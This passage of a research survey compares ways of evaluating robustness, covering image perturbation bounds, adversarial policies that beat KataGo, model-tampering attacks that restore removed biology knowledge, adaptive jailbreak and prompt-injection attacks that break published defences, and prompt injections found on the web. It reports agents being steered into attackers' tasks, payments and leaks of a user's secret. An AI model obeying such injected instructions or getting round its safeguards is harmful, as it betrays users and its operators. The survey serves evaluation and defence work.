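For example, let ρ and σ both be 1, let s(v) = 3v, and let two models each have a loss of 0.6 under the training attack. If the first model's variation is 0.1, its loss under the new attack is at most 0.9. If the second model's variation is 2, the bound is 6.6, which is too high to be useful, even though both models have the same loss under the training attack.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S(x) contains only the unaltered picture, the known variation is zero for every model, even one that does badly under attack, so clean accuracy alone guarantees nothing about attacks. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists between norm balls when the feature extractor is linear and does not stretch some directions far more than others. For deep networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of a network for each training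 norm, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation, but this test covered only L∞ and L2 changes. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

The theory suggests a practical remedy, which is to penalise variation during training. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L∞ or warping | Any of five attacks |
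|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 1.10% |
| With the penalty on variation | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 14.72% |

The two models are practically tied in the L∞ test, yet when the attacker may also warp the picture, the second is right eleven times as often. Clean accuracy points the wrong way, since the penalty lowered it by 13 points. No one looking only at the two standard scores would have chosen the second model for its resistance to unforeseen attacks. (The five attacks include L∞ changes of 12/255, which is a larger budget and not a different kind of change.)

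### Predicting attacks on language models

Evaluators of language models also need to predict the results of attacks they have not run. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether model tampering attacks can help. These attacks change a model's weights or internal activations instead of only its input.

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight methods for removing biology knowledge that could help someone do harm. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. The team then tried to restore the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that changed the input and six that tampered with the model itself. They measured each attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

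The results cover 65 models and 11 attacks. If a single quality called robustness determined every result, one number per model would be enough to reproduce them all. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the smallest set of such numbers, called components, that reproduces most of the variation. Three components explained 89% of it, so the attacks measure far fewer than 11 separate things.

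The attacks don't all measure the same thing either. The most important component separated two fine-tuning attacks, which briefly retrain the model on biology papers, from the other nine. The 89% may also make the attacks look more alike than they are. Che and colleagues describe centring the results but don't mention putting the attacks on a common scale, and without that step attacks with large effects would count for more. Almost all the models come in groups of eight, each group from a single training run, so there are fewer than 65 independent cases.

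Models that revealed more knowledge under milder forms of tampering, when Che and colleagues disturbed their activations, deleted some of their weights or fine-tuned them on harmless text, also tended to reveal more under the best input attack. A formula that used four input attacks as predictors had a correlation of r = 0.77 with the result under the best input attack, which means it explained about 59% of the variation. A four-attack formula that could also use tampering attacks had r = 0.83 and explained about 69%.

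The better of the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. An evaluator could therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what input attacks might achieve. The pattern is only empirical, because changing a model's weights does not include every possible input as a special case.

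A cautious estimate can be far from an accurate one, as the test scores for three removal methods show:

| Model | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

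Representation rerouting withstood the input attacks almost completely, but tampering restored nearly all of the lost knowledge. The tampering score of 0.66 would therefore have been a very poor forecast of what the input attacks in the study could do. An evaluator who assumed that all the lost knowledge could be recovered from every model would have been nearly as cautious without running any experiment, so the figure of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence of predictive power than the correlations are. For a model whose weights are public, tampering is a realistic threat, and 0.66 is the relevant figure. The method that did resist tampering left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

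All 65 models descend from one base model, and models built from others may behave differently. Che and colleagues repeated the study with nine models that other developers had fine-tuned, eight of them to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to do better than input attacks. But with only nine models, they found no clear evidence that the results of tampering and input attacks were reliably correlated.

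### Plain requests as a predictor

A predictor that needed much less computation also did well. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 open language models with six methods, which together produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 727 prompts worked. They also sent each model the unaltered requests, once each.

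The plain requests seldom succeeded, usually less than 5% of the time. But across six model families, they ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set of attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order). Two other low-compute tests reached 0.79 and 0.90. The full set took about 29 minutes of computing per request, compared with about a second for a plain request.

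Results on plain requests predict the order of the models much better than they predict how often attacks on them will succeed. Most of the models complied with only a few per cent of the plain requests, but their results under the full set of attacks varied widely. A model that refuses 98% of plain requests may be among the more robust ones and still comply with many of those requests when a determined attacker makes them.

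The ranking also requires enough requests. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, there is a 60% chance that it complies with none in a sample of 50, compared with 5% for a sample of 300. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than the other two tests only with about 50 or more requests, and they expect that number to grow as models improve.

Some of the agreement may arise because the same two automatic judges scored the plain requests and the attacks, so a model whose style confuses the judges could do badly on both. The study also covers fairly small models, many of them variants of one another. The ranking on plain requests might stop predicting results under attack if developers optimised for it, for example by teaching a model to refuse only plain requests. Kang and colleagues saw something like this with images, where training harder on the L∞ test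 eventually made its results diverge from those on the other tests. However, Beyer and colleagues followed one model through a type of safety training and found that its results on plain requests still tracked its progress against the full attacks.

### Do low scores predict weakness?

Low accuracy under small pixel changes proves that a model is weak against any attacker who can make such changes, but it is poor evidence of weakness against an attacker who can make only other kinds of change. The warping-trained model classified 0.1% of pictures correctly under L∞ changes and 53.9% under warping. It would be a better choice than the L∞-trained model against someone who can tilt a camera but cannot edit the image file.

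Comparisons between different types of model are especially unreliable. An older ConvNeXt model had a UA2 score of 10.6%, while a newer-generation one of the same size had 19.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the improvement to a new form of pretraining and a change in the network's design, neither of which made the newer model robust to L∞ attacks. Ruling out every model with an L∞ accuracy of zero would have excluded some of the better ones.

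Carlini and colleagues argued that a model that cannot withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. The results are consistent with this in absolute terms, since ConvNeXt-V2-large still got about four out of five pictures wrong under the unforeseen attacks. But the models with the highest L∞ accuracy did as badly or nearly as badly. Because almost every model fails, one would expect failure from any image classifier, and a low L∞ score adds little to that expectation.

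For language models, the plain-request test gives better reason to trust a bad result. A model that complies with many unaltered harmful requests already fails against the least skilled attacker, and Beyer and colleagues found that the full set of attacks almost always succeeded on such models.

### Do high scores predict strength?

A high L∞ score does predict some improvement under other attacks over an undefended model of the same design. L∞ training raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%. Robustness to L∞ changes can even carry over completely to another attack. In Dai and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, L∞-trained models lost no accuracy when the attacker could also recolour the picture.

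But a high score does not mean that a model will withstand a kind of attack it was not trained on. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base had the highest L∞ accuracy in the table, 58.0%, but its accuracy was 47.9% under the wood attack and only 2.5% under kaleidoscope. UA2 averages over the eight attacks, whereas a real attacker would use whichever works. If the attacker can choose among all eight for each picture, this model's accuracy is at most 2.5%, and the L∞-trained ResNet-50's is at most 0.7%.

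A high L∞ score also doesn't predict better results when nobody is attacking. Kaufmann and colleagues applied the eight kinds of change at random as well as optimising them. Under the random changes, the undefended ResNet-50 was right 55.2% of the time, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. All three kept between 72% and 77% of their accuracy on unaltered images, so the difference comes from the trained models' lower accuracy on those images. Liu and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training made models less accurate on most sets of naturally unusual pictures, such as drawings or objects seen from odd angles.

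Some training methods raise UA2 by exposing the model to more variety. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training at 4/255 gave a UA2 of 37.3%, and adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, raised it to 45.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0%. In a separate comparison, a method that learns to generate varied training noise reached 51.1%, while an L∞-trained model reached 39.8%. A high score on an attack the developer never trained on is therefore better evidence of general robustness than an equally high score on the training attack.

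Even that evidence weakens once the attacks become familiar. The eight attacks in ImageNet-UA are public, so they remain unforeseen only if developers choose not to tune their models against them. Che and colleagues' withheld attack gives some idea of the difference. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly with it than with the published input attacks, although two forms of tampering, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, still helped to predict its success.

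## Attacks built from scratch against game-playing systems and language models

A small-perturbation test starts from an input that the attacker did not choose and changes it slightly. Someone playing a game against a program or typing to a chatbot usually has no such starting input, because they can make any legal move or write any message. Researchers have tried to adapt small-perturbation attacks to these systems, but the most damaging attacks were not limited to small changes.

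### Two extra stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The strongest programs play far better than any person. They combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible future moves.

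Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, defined a small perturbation for Go. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones in places where they made no difference. Because any added stone is visible, they defined "small" by the effect on the game. A strong program had to confirm that the new stones changed the chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target program then chose a losing move or badly misjudged who was ahead.

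The main target was KataGo, the strongest public Go program. When it played without search, adding two stones was enough to cause an error in all 19 test games. When it searched 50 continuations per move, the added stones made it misjudge the position in 58% of the same games and choose a losing move in 68%. Amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them.

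This test carefully adapts the image test and has the same weakness, because a real opponent can't add extra stones to the board. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone who could force KataGo to make particular moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This objection resembles the one about knocking over a stop sign.

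### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues allowed the attacker only legal moves. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and using the adversary's side of the games as training data. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Lan and colleagues objected that these wins depended on an unusual way of counting the score. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo so that it could not end games early, which stopped the first adversary completely, and then trained another. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the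 game, often until one move before the capture.

The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

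Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned to use the same strategy without computer help, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Tests of average skill would not have revealed this weakness. Ratings summarise results against ordinary opponents and rest on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weaker ones. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

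A search within a norm ball would have missed this error for a different reason. Adding two stones to a recorded game completes a ring only if the game already contains most of one. Small changes do matter once a ring is nearly complete. When the researchers compared two boards that differed by one stone, only one of which had a closed ring, they found strong differences in KataGo's internal activations. A search around such a board might well have found the error, but someone would first have had to know to start there. The adversary reached such a board through a long series of legal moves.

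### Defending a Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with these rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary was winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new winning strategy and the defender learned to stop it. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network's reliance on local patterns. The main results from both studies were:

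| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
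| Nine-round defender | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, but the rows can't be used to rank them because the attackers had different amounts of training. The newly trained attacker almost always lost to the nine-round defender once the defender searched more. But every defended program still lost often to some attacker, usually through a variation on the ring that people find no harder to handle than the original. The transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks were not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions.

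They also had to define robustness without a norm ball, and chose three criteria. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and training an opponent that beats it should take a lot of computation. More speculatively, it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play. The second criterion measures the computation an attack needs instead of the size of a change. The last attacker in the nine-round series used 26% as much computation as its victim, and the newly trained one used less than 5%.

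Defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation, but finding new attackers took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program, if researchers can find attacks with less computation.

### Why language models are harder to test

Go at least has fixed rules and a clear winner. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who test language models have lost both advantages.

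An image attacker has to preserve what a picture shows, but a chatbot should refuse to give harmful instructions whatever the user types, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Some also allow model tampering attacks, in which the attacker changes the model itself. These would be pointless against an image classifier, since an attacker could retrain it to fail, but someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may have good reason to alter it.

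An attack is hard to define when there are no limits on the input. If a user asks a model to repeat harmful text they typed themselves, the output is harmful but the user has gained nothing. The output is also hard to judge, because non-experts may be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Automated judges can make the test circular, since a defence that screens its answers with the same judge the evaluators use will always get a perfect score. A model that refuses every request will also get a perfect score, so a test has to measure usefulness too.

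The search is also harder because words are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but no word lies halfway between two others, so gradients are a poor guide. GCG is probably the attack most similar to a small-perturbation attack, because it only adds a short string to the request. It usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

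The attacker still faces some limits, but they come from the system under attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker can write anything in the email but can't change the user's request or the developer's instructions. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for limits like these, which follow from the attacker's situation.

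### Twelve defences and adapted attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; published at the USENIX Security 2026 conference), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

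Developers had mostly tested such defences in one of two ways. Some reused a fixed list of attacks that had worked on older models, as in the papers on the detector PromptGuard and the hidden check MELON. Others ran general-purpose attack programs with little computation and without adapting them to the defence. For most of the 12 defences, developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

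Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop that proposes attacks, scores the results, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. For some defences, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on attacks, the reported attack success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adapted ones. The adapted attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised instructions, and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which both rely on training. Circuit Breakers is based on representation rerouting, which had withstood input attacks almost completely when Che and colleagues used it to remove biology knowledge.

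Two defences kept the attack success rate below 90%. One of them, the detector PIGuard, held it to 71%. Data Sentinel, a hidden check, had originally caught almost all attacks, including GCG and some simple adaptive ones. But adapted attacks got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as high as with no defence.

The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office and travel tasks. The same search attack, limited to 800 queries, gave these results for two models:

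| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
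| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some attack goals that were impossible to achieve with that detector, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON appeared to solve the problem under the fixed attack but failed most of the time under the search. PIGuard also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by almost half.

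### People against programs

People were already outperforming automatic attacks in 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defences built on the same Llama 3 model. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful goals. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages. The researchers also ran six automatic attacks limited to a single message, and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded.

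On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, human testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the six automatic attacks combined. On the fourth, CYGNET, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, although its developers had reported 0% under automatic attacks in a somewhat different test. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. The automatic attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the defences, since CYGNET resisted them better than representation rerouting did but was easier for people to break.

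The study can't show how much of the testers' success came from human ingenuity and how much from longer conversations. The testers could also vary the model's randomness, while some of the automatic attacks had access to its weights. Their results aren't an upper limit on what an attacker could do. The testers were less successful at recovering biosecurity knowledge that developers had removed from a model, and Li and colleagues suspect that attackers would need training in the subject.

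Nasr and colleagues later compared people with a much stronger automatic attack, a search program. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 combinations of task, model and defence were attacked by both the participants and the program. On each of the 29, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. But this compares the best result from a crowd with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. The crowd's advantage may therefore come largely from its size and variety.

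The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence in such a competition. On one task, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini when MELON was added. On another, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. The rise more plausibly came from different or more practised attackers than from the detector, which seems unlikely to have made the system so much easier to attack.

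### What the first attempt misses

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from further attempts. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, each of which gives an AI model a job, such as assessing a supplier, and lets the attacker write one part of the material it reads. A program then checks whether the model broke a specific rule, for example by giving the supplier an undeserved high score. Three models played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The success rates against each defender were:

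| Defender | First round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, for the full 15 rounds. By either count, a test that stopped after the first round would have missed nearly all the failures. The success rate was still rising at round 15.

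The defender starts a new conversation each round, while the attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies. Some increase would be expected from repetition alone, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, giving 15 tries both to attackers that could see their earlier attempts and to attackers that could not. The first group won 13 of 36 contests and the second won none. In this small sample, the attackers gained more from learning than from extra tries.

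In another experiment, giving the *defender* a memory of earlier rounds had the opposite effect, lowering the share of contests that attackers won from 57% to 31%. A website that keeps all of a user's messages in one conversation may therefore be harder to attack than one that lets the user start a new one, although the human testers of 2024 did very well within single conversations.

The benchmark also shows why lists of old attacks go out of date. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful contests and resent them unchanged to all three models. They worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten but only 12% on the other two. A low success rate for reused attacks may mean only that the attacks were written for a different model.

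### Can adaptive attacks rank defences?

Supporters of fixed tests can reply that adaptive attacks are open-ended, take a lot of work and are hard to reproduce. If one team spends a week attacking defence A and another spends an afternoon on defence B, comparing the two success rates can't establish which defence is better. A fixed list of 500 attacks is at least the same for everyone.

Li and colleagues estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automatic attacks. In the replay experiment, exact copies of successful attacks failed about a third of the time on the same model. Nasr and colleagues say their results for the 12 defences are not necessarily comparable, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack that seemed most promising for each one. They also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken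 rather than how hard it was to break.

But an adaptive attack can refute a defence's claims without ranking defences, however long the attack took to develop. Adaptive attacks also don't always need many queries. In the AgentDojo tests on Gemini, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Researchers can also rank defences under adaptive attack if they fix the attacker's budget and let the attacker choose the content. The AgentDojo table does this with a limit of 800 queries, but the ranking depends on the model. PIGuard was clearly the best defence for Gemini, where Spotlighting had almost no effect, but Spotlighting did slightly better than PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team's defence used the same underlying model and faced other teams' attacks. Success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between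 the strongest and weakest defences. Such a ranking depends on which attackers took part, and a more inventive attacker might change it.

A model's overall rank can also differ from its rank on the attack that matters most to a buyer. In follow-up tests of 60 contests per model, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret 30 times, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Attackers who used forged authority to get a paper accepted succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. The order of the averages also depends on the judge's criteria. A broader rule for counting leaked information raised Opus's total from 25 failures in 315 to 48 and GPT-5.4's from 30 to 34, which reversed their order.

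Fixed lists are easier to reproduce, but they can give the same wrong ranking every time, as the automatic attacks did for CYGNET. They don't always fail this way. Beyer and colleagues found that unaltered requests ranked open models in almost the same order as a large set of automatic attacks, although they did not adapt their attacks to particular defences or use human attackers.

### Fixed tests worth keeping

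Fixed attacks are useful for checking that old flaws have not come back. After each update, a developer can easily rerun every attack that ever worked on the system, and any success reveals a flaw that still needs fixing. If none succeeds, the developer learns only that those attacks no longer work. KataGo's developer knew only this much when the original adversary stopped winning, and a retrained adversary began winning shortly afterward.

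Ordinary tasks also make good fixed tests, because a user who just wants help isn't trying to get round the defence. Without such a test, PIGuard's relatively good result in the AgentDojo table would look better than it is. In the competition Jain and colleagues ran, the median team's defence answered 96.6% of harmless requests helpfully on the first try, so a defence that refused too many of them would have stood out.

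Fixed scenarios with a live attacker have some of the advantages of both methods. The attacker adapts the attacks to each defence, while the task, the part of the input the attacker controls, the number of tries and the rule for success stay the same.

Small perturbations are still useful in Go, where Lan and colleagues suggest using their altered positions to test generalisation. A program that generalises well should still find a good move after someone adds two pointless stones. Failing this test reveals a real gap in the program's play, even if no opponent could ever place those stones. But a program may pass and still lose to an opponent that builds a ring of stones.

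## What attackers outside the laboratory do

Records from deployed systems are one way to check the assumptions that every robustness test makes about attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The group included researchers from Meta and two security companies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no evidence of an attacker who had computed gradients. They then studied a phishing detector, a spam filter and a hacking contest.

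### Phishing pages and stretched logos

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to get people to type in their passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deployed deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have known for decades. They also published screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

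*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers' tricks included restyling a company's name and stretching its logo. Anyone who can edit a picture can do this without knowing that a model will examine the page. Stretching a logo is a content-preserving change of the kind Gilmer and colleagues described, and the result usually lies far outside a norm ball around the original image.

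The sample may have left out the most successful evasions. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe one company's detector, which compares each page with stored pages from known brands and computes a confidence that the page is an imitation. The detector blocks pages with high confidence, queues those in the middle for analysts, and treats those with low confidence as harmless. If the 9,000 pages came from a queue like this, as their description suggests, they would not include any page with low confidence, which is the result an attacker would be seeking by optimising a logo against the detector.

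A phisher also has to fool people after getting past the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from the analysts' queue to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily spotted poorly made pages, which made up most of the queue, but some well-made pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts. A test that counts only the detector's errors gives both kinds of page the same weight.

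Ji and colleagues worked with a much larger collection, 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They ran seven detectors on real phishing pages and, for each of six detectors, sorted 1,000 missed pages by hand. In 35% to 76% of the misses by the four detectors that rely on logos, phishers had made a visible change, which meant removing the logo, recolouring it, putting text over it or using an old version. The other missed pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these may be deliberate adversarial examples, since many scored not far below the detection threshold.

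That is weak evidence of intent. Every page in the sample had escaped detection, so a good copy of a logo would tend to score a little below the threshold whether or not anyone had optimised it. The detectors were research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained, not the ones the phishers had faced. A phisher may also have used an old logo only because they copied an old page.

### Layers, queries and working time

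An attacker usually has to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam filter had four layers when Apruzzese and colleagues described it. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and every layer combines machine learning with other methods. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which action triggered it. The robust accuracy of the last layer's model would be a poor measure of how hard the whole filter is to evade.

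The third case study concerns a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A phisher short of time might prefer the third-place team's method, although a test that counts queries would rank it lower. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

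### What practitioners say

Surveys can uncover attacks that never become public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Three reported evasion and two reported tampering with training. In one of the evasion cases, job applicants sent spam to improve their strategy. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. Of the other 19 practitioners who said yes, nine gave answers too vague to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems.

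The count of three probably misses some evasion. One respondent, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered the spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. That is a black-box attack by trial and error, but it isn't one of the three because the respondent mentioned it in connection with a privacy attack.

A later survey asked what outsiders can do to deployed systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 practitioners. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

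| Queries an outsider can make | Share of practitioners | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

(The other 19.1% did not answer.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, since most of the papers fall in a query range that few practitioners reported. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works under any higher limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of practitioners (the last three rows combined) have systems that would allow such an attack.

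The white-box figure may also understate the risk. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had built. Where the original model is public, an attacker can use its gradients to craft attacks and try them on the fine-tuned version, though these attacks often fail to transfer. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but they recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample may be unrepresentative in ways this margin doesn't cover. They also left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

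### Hidden instructions on web pages

Companies have since connected language models to email and the web, where attackers can hide prompt injections in what the models read. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that one cannot solve this problem once and move on.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many early matches were research papers and security articles that quoted examples, which Google removed using its Gemini model and human reviewers. According to SecurityWeek, the rest included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

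Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers have "yet not productionized this research at scale". A summary on daily.dev adds that detections of malicious prompt injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and that Google expects more attacks as automation makes them cheaper.

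Other searches also found mostly simple attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of pages, most of them built from a few recurring templates. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are technical messages that a server sends with a page and that people rarely see. Andrews found 7,959 sites that addressed AI agents in their headers, but only 30 injection attempts. Andrews's employer sells protection for AI agents, so it has no commercial reason to play down the threat, which makes the low number more credible.

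Reports from later in 2026 describe attackers with clearer aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The senders aren't always criminals. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions in order to prevent abuse. The company said in December that it would stop.

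The web searches count attempted injections whether or not they succeed, so an instruction that every agent ignores counts as much as one that gets an agent to empty an account. The searches are still useful for building tests, because if most injections come from a few templates, a fixed list of those templates represents current attacks fairly well. The list would stop being representative once attackers adapted their messages to each defence, as the attackers in laboratory tests did.

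### Attacks that nobody recorded

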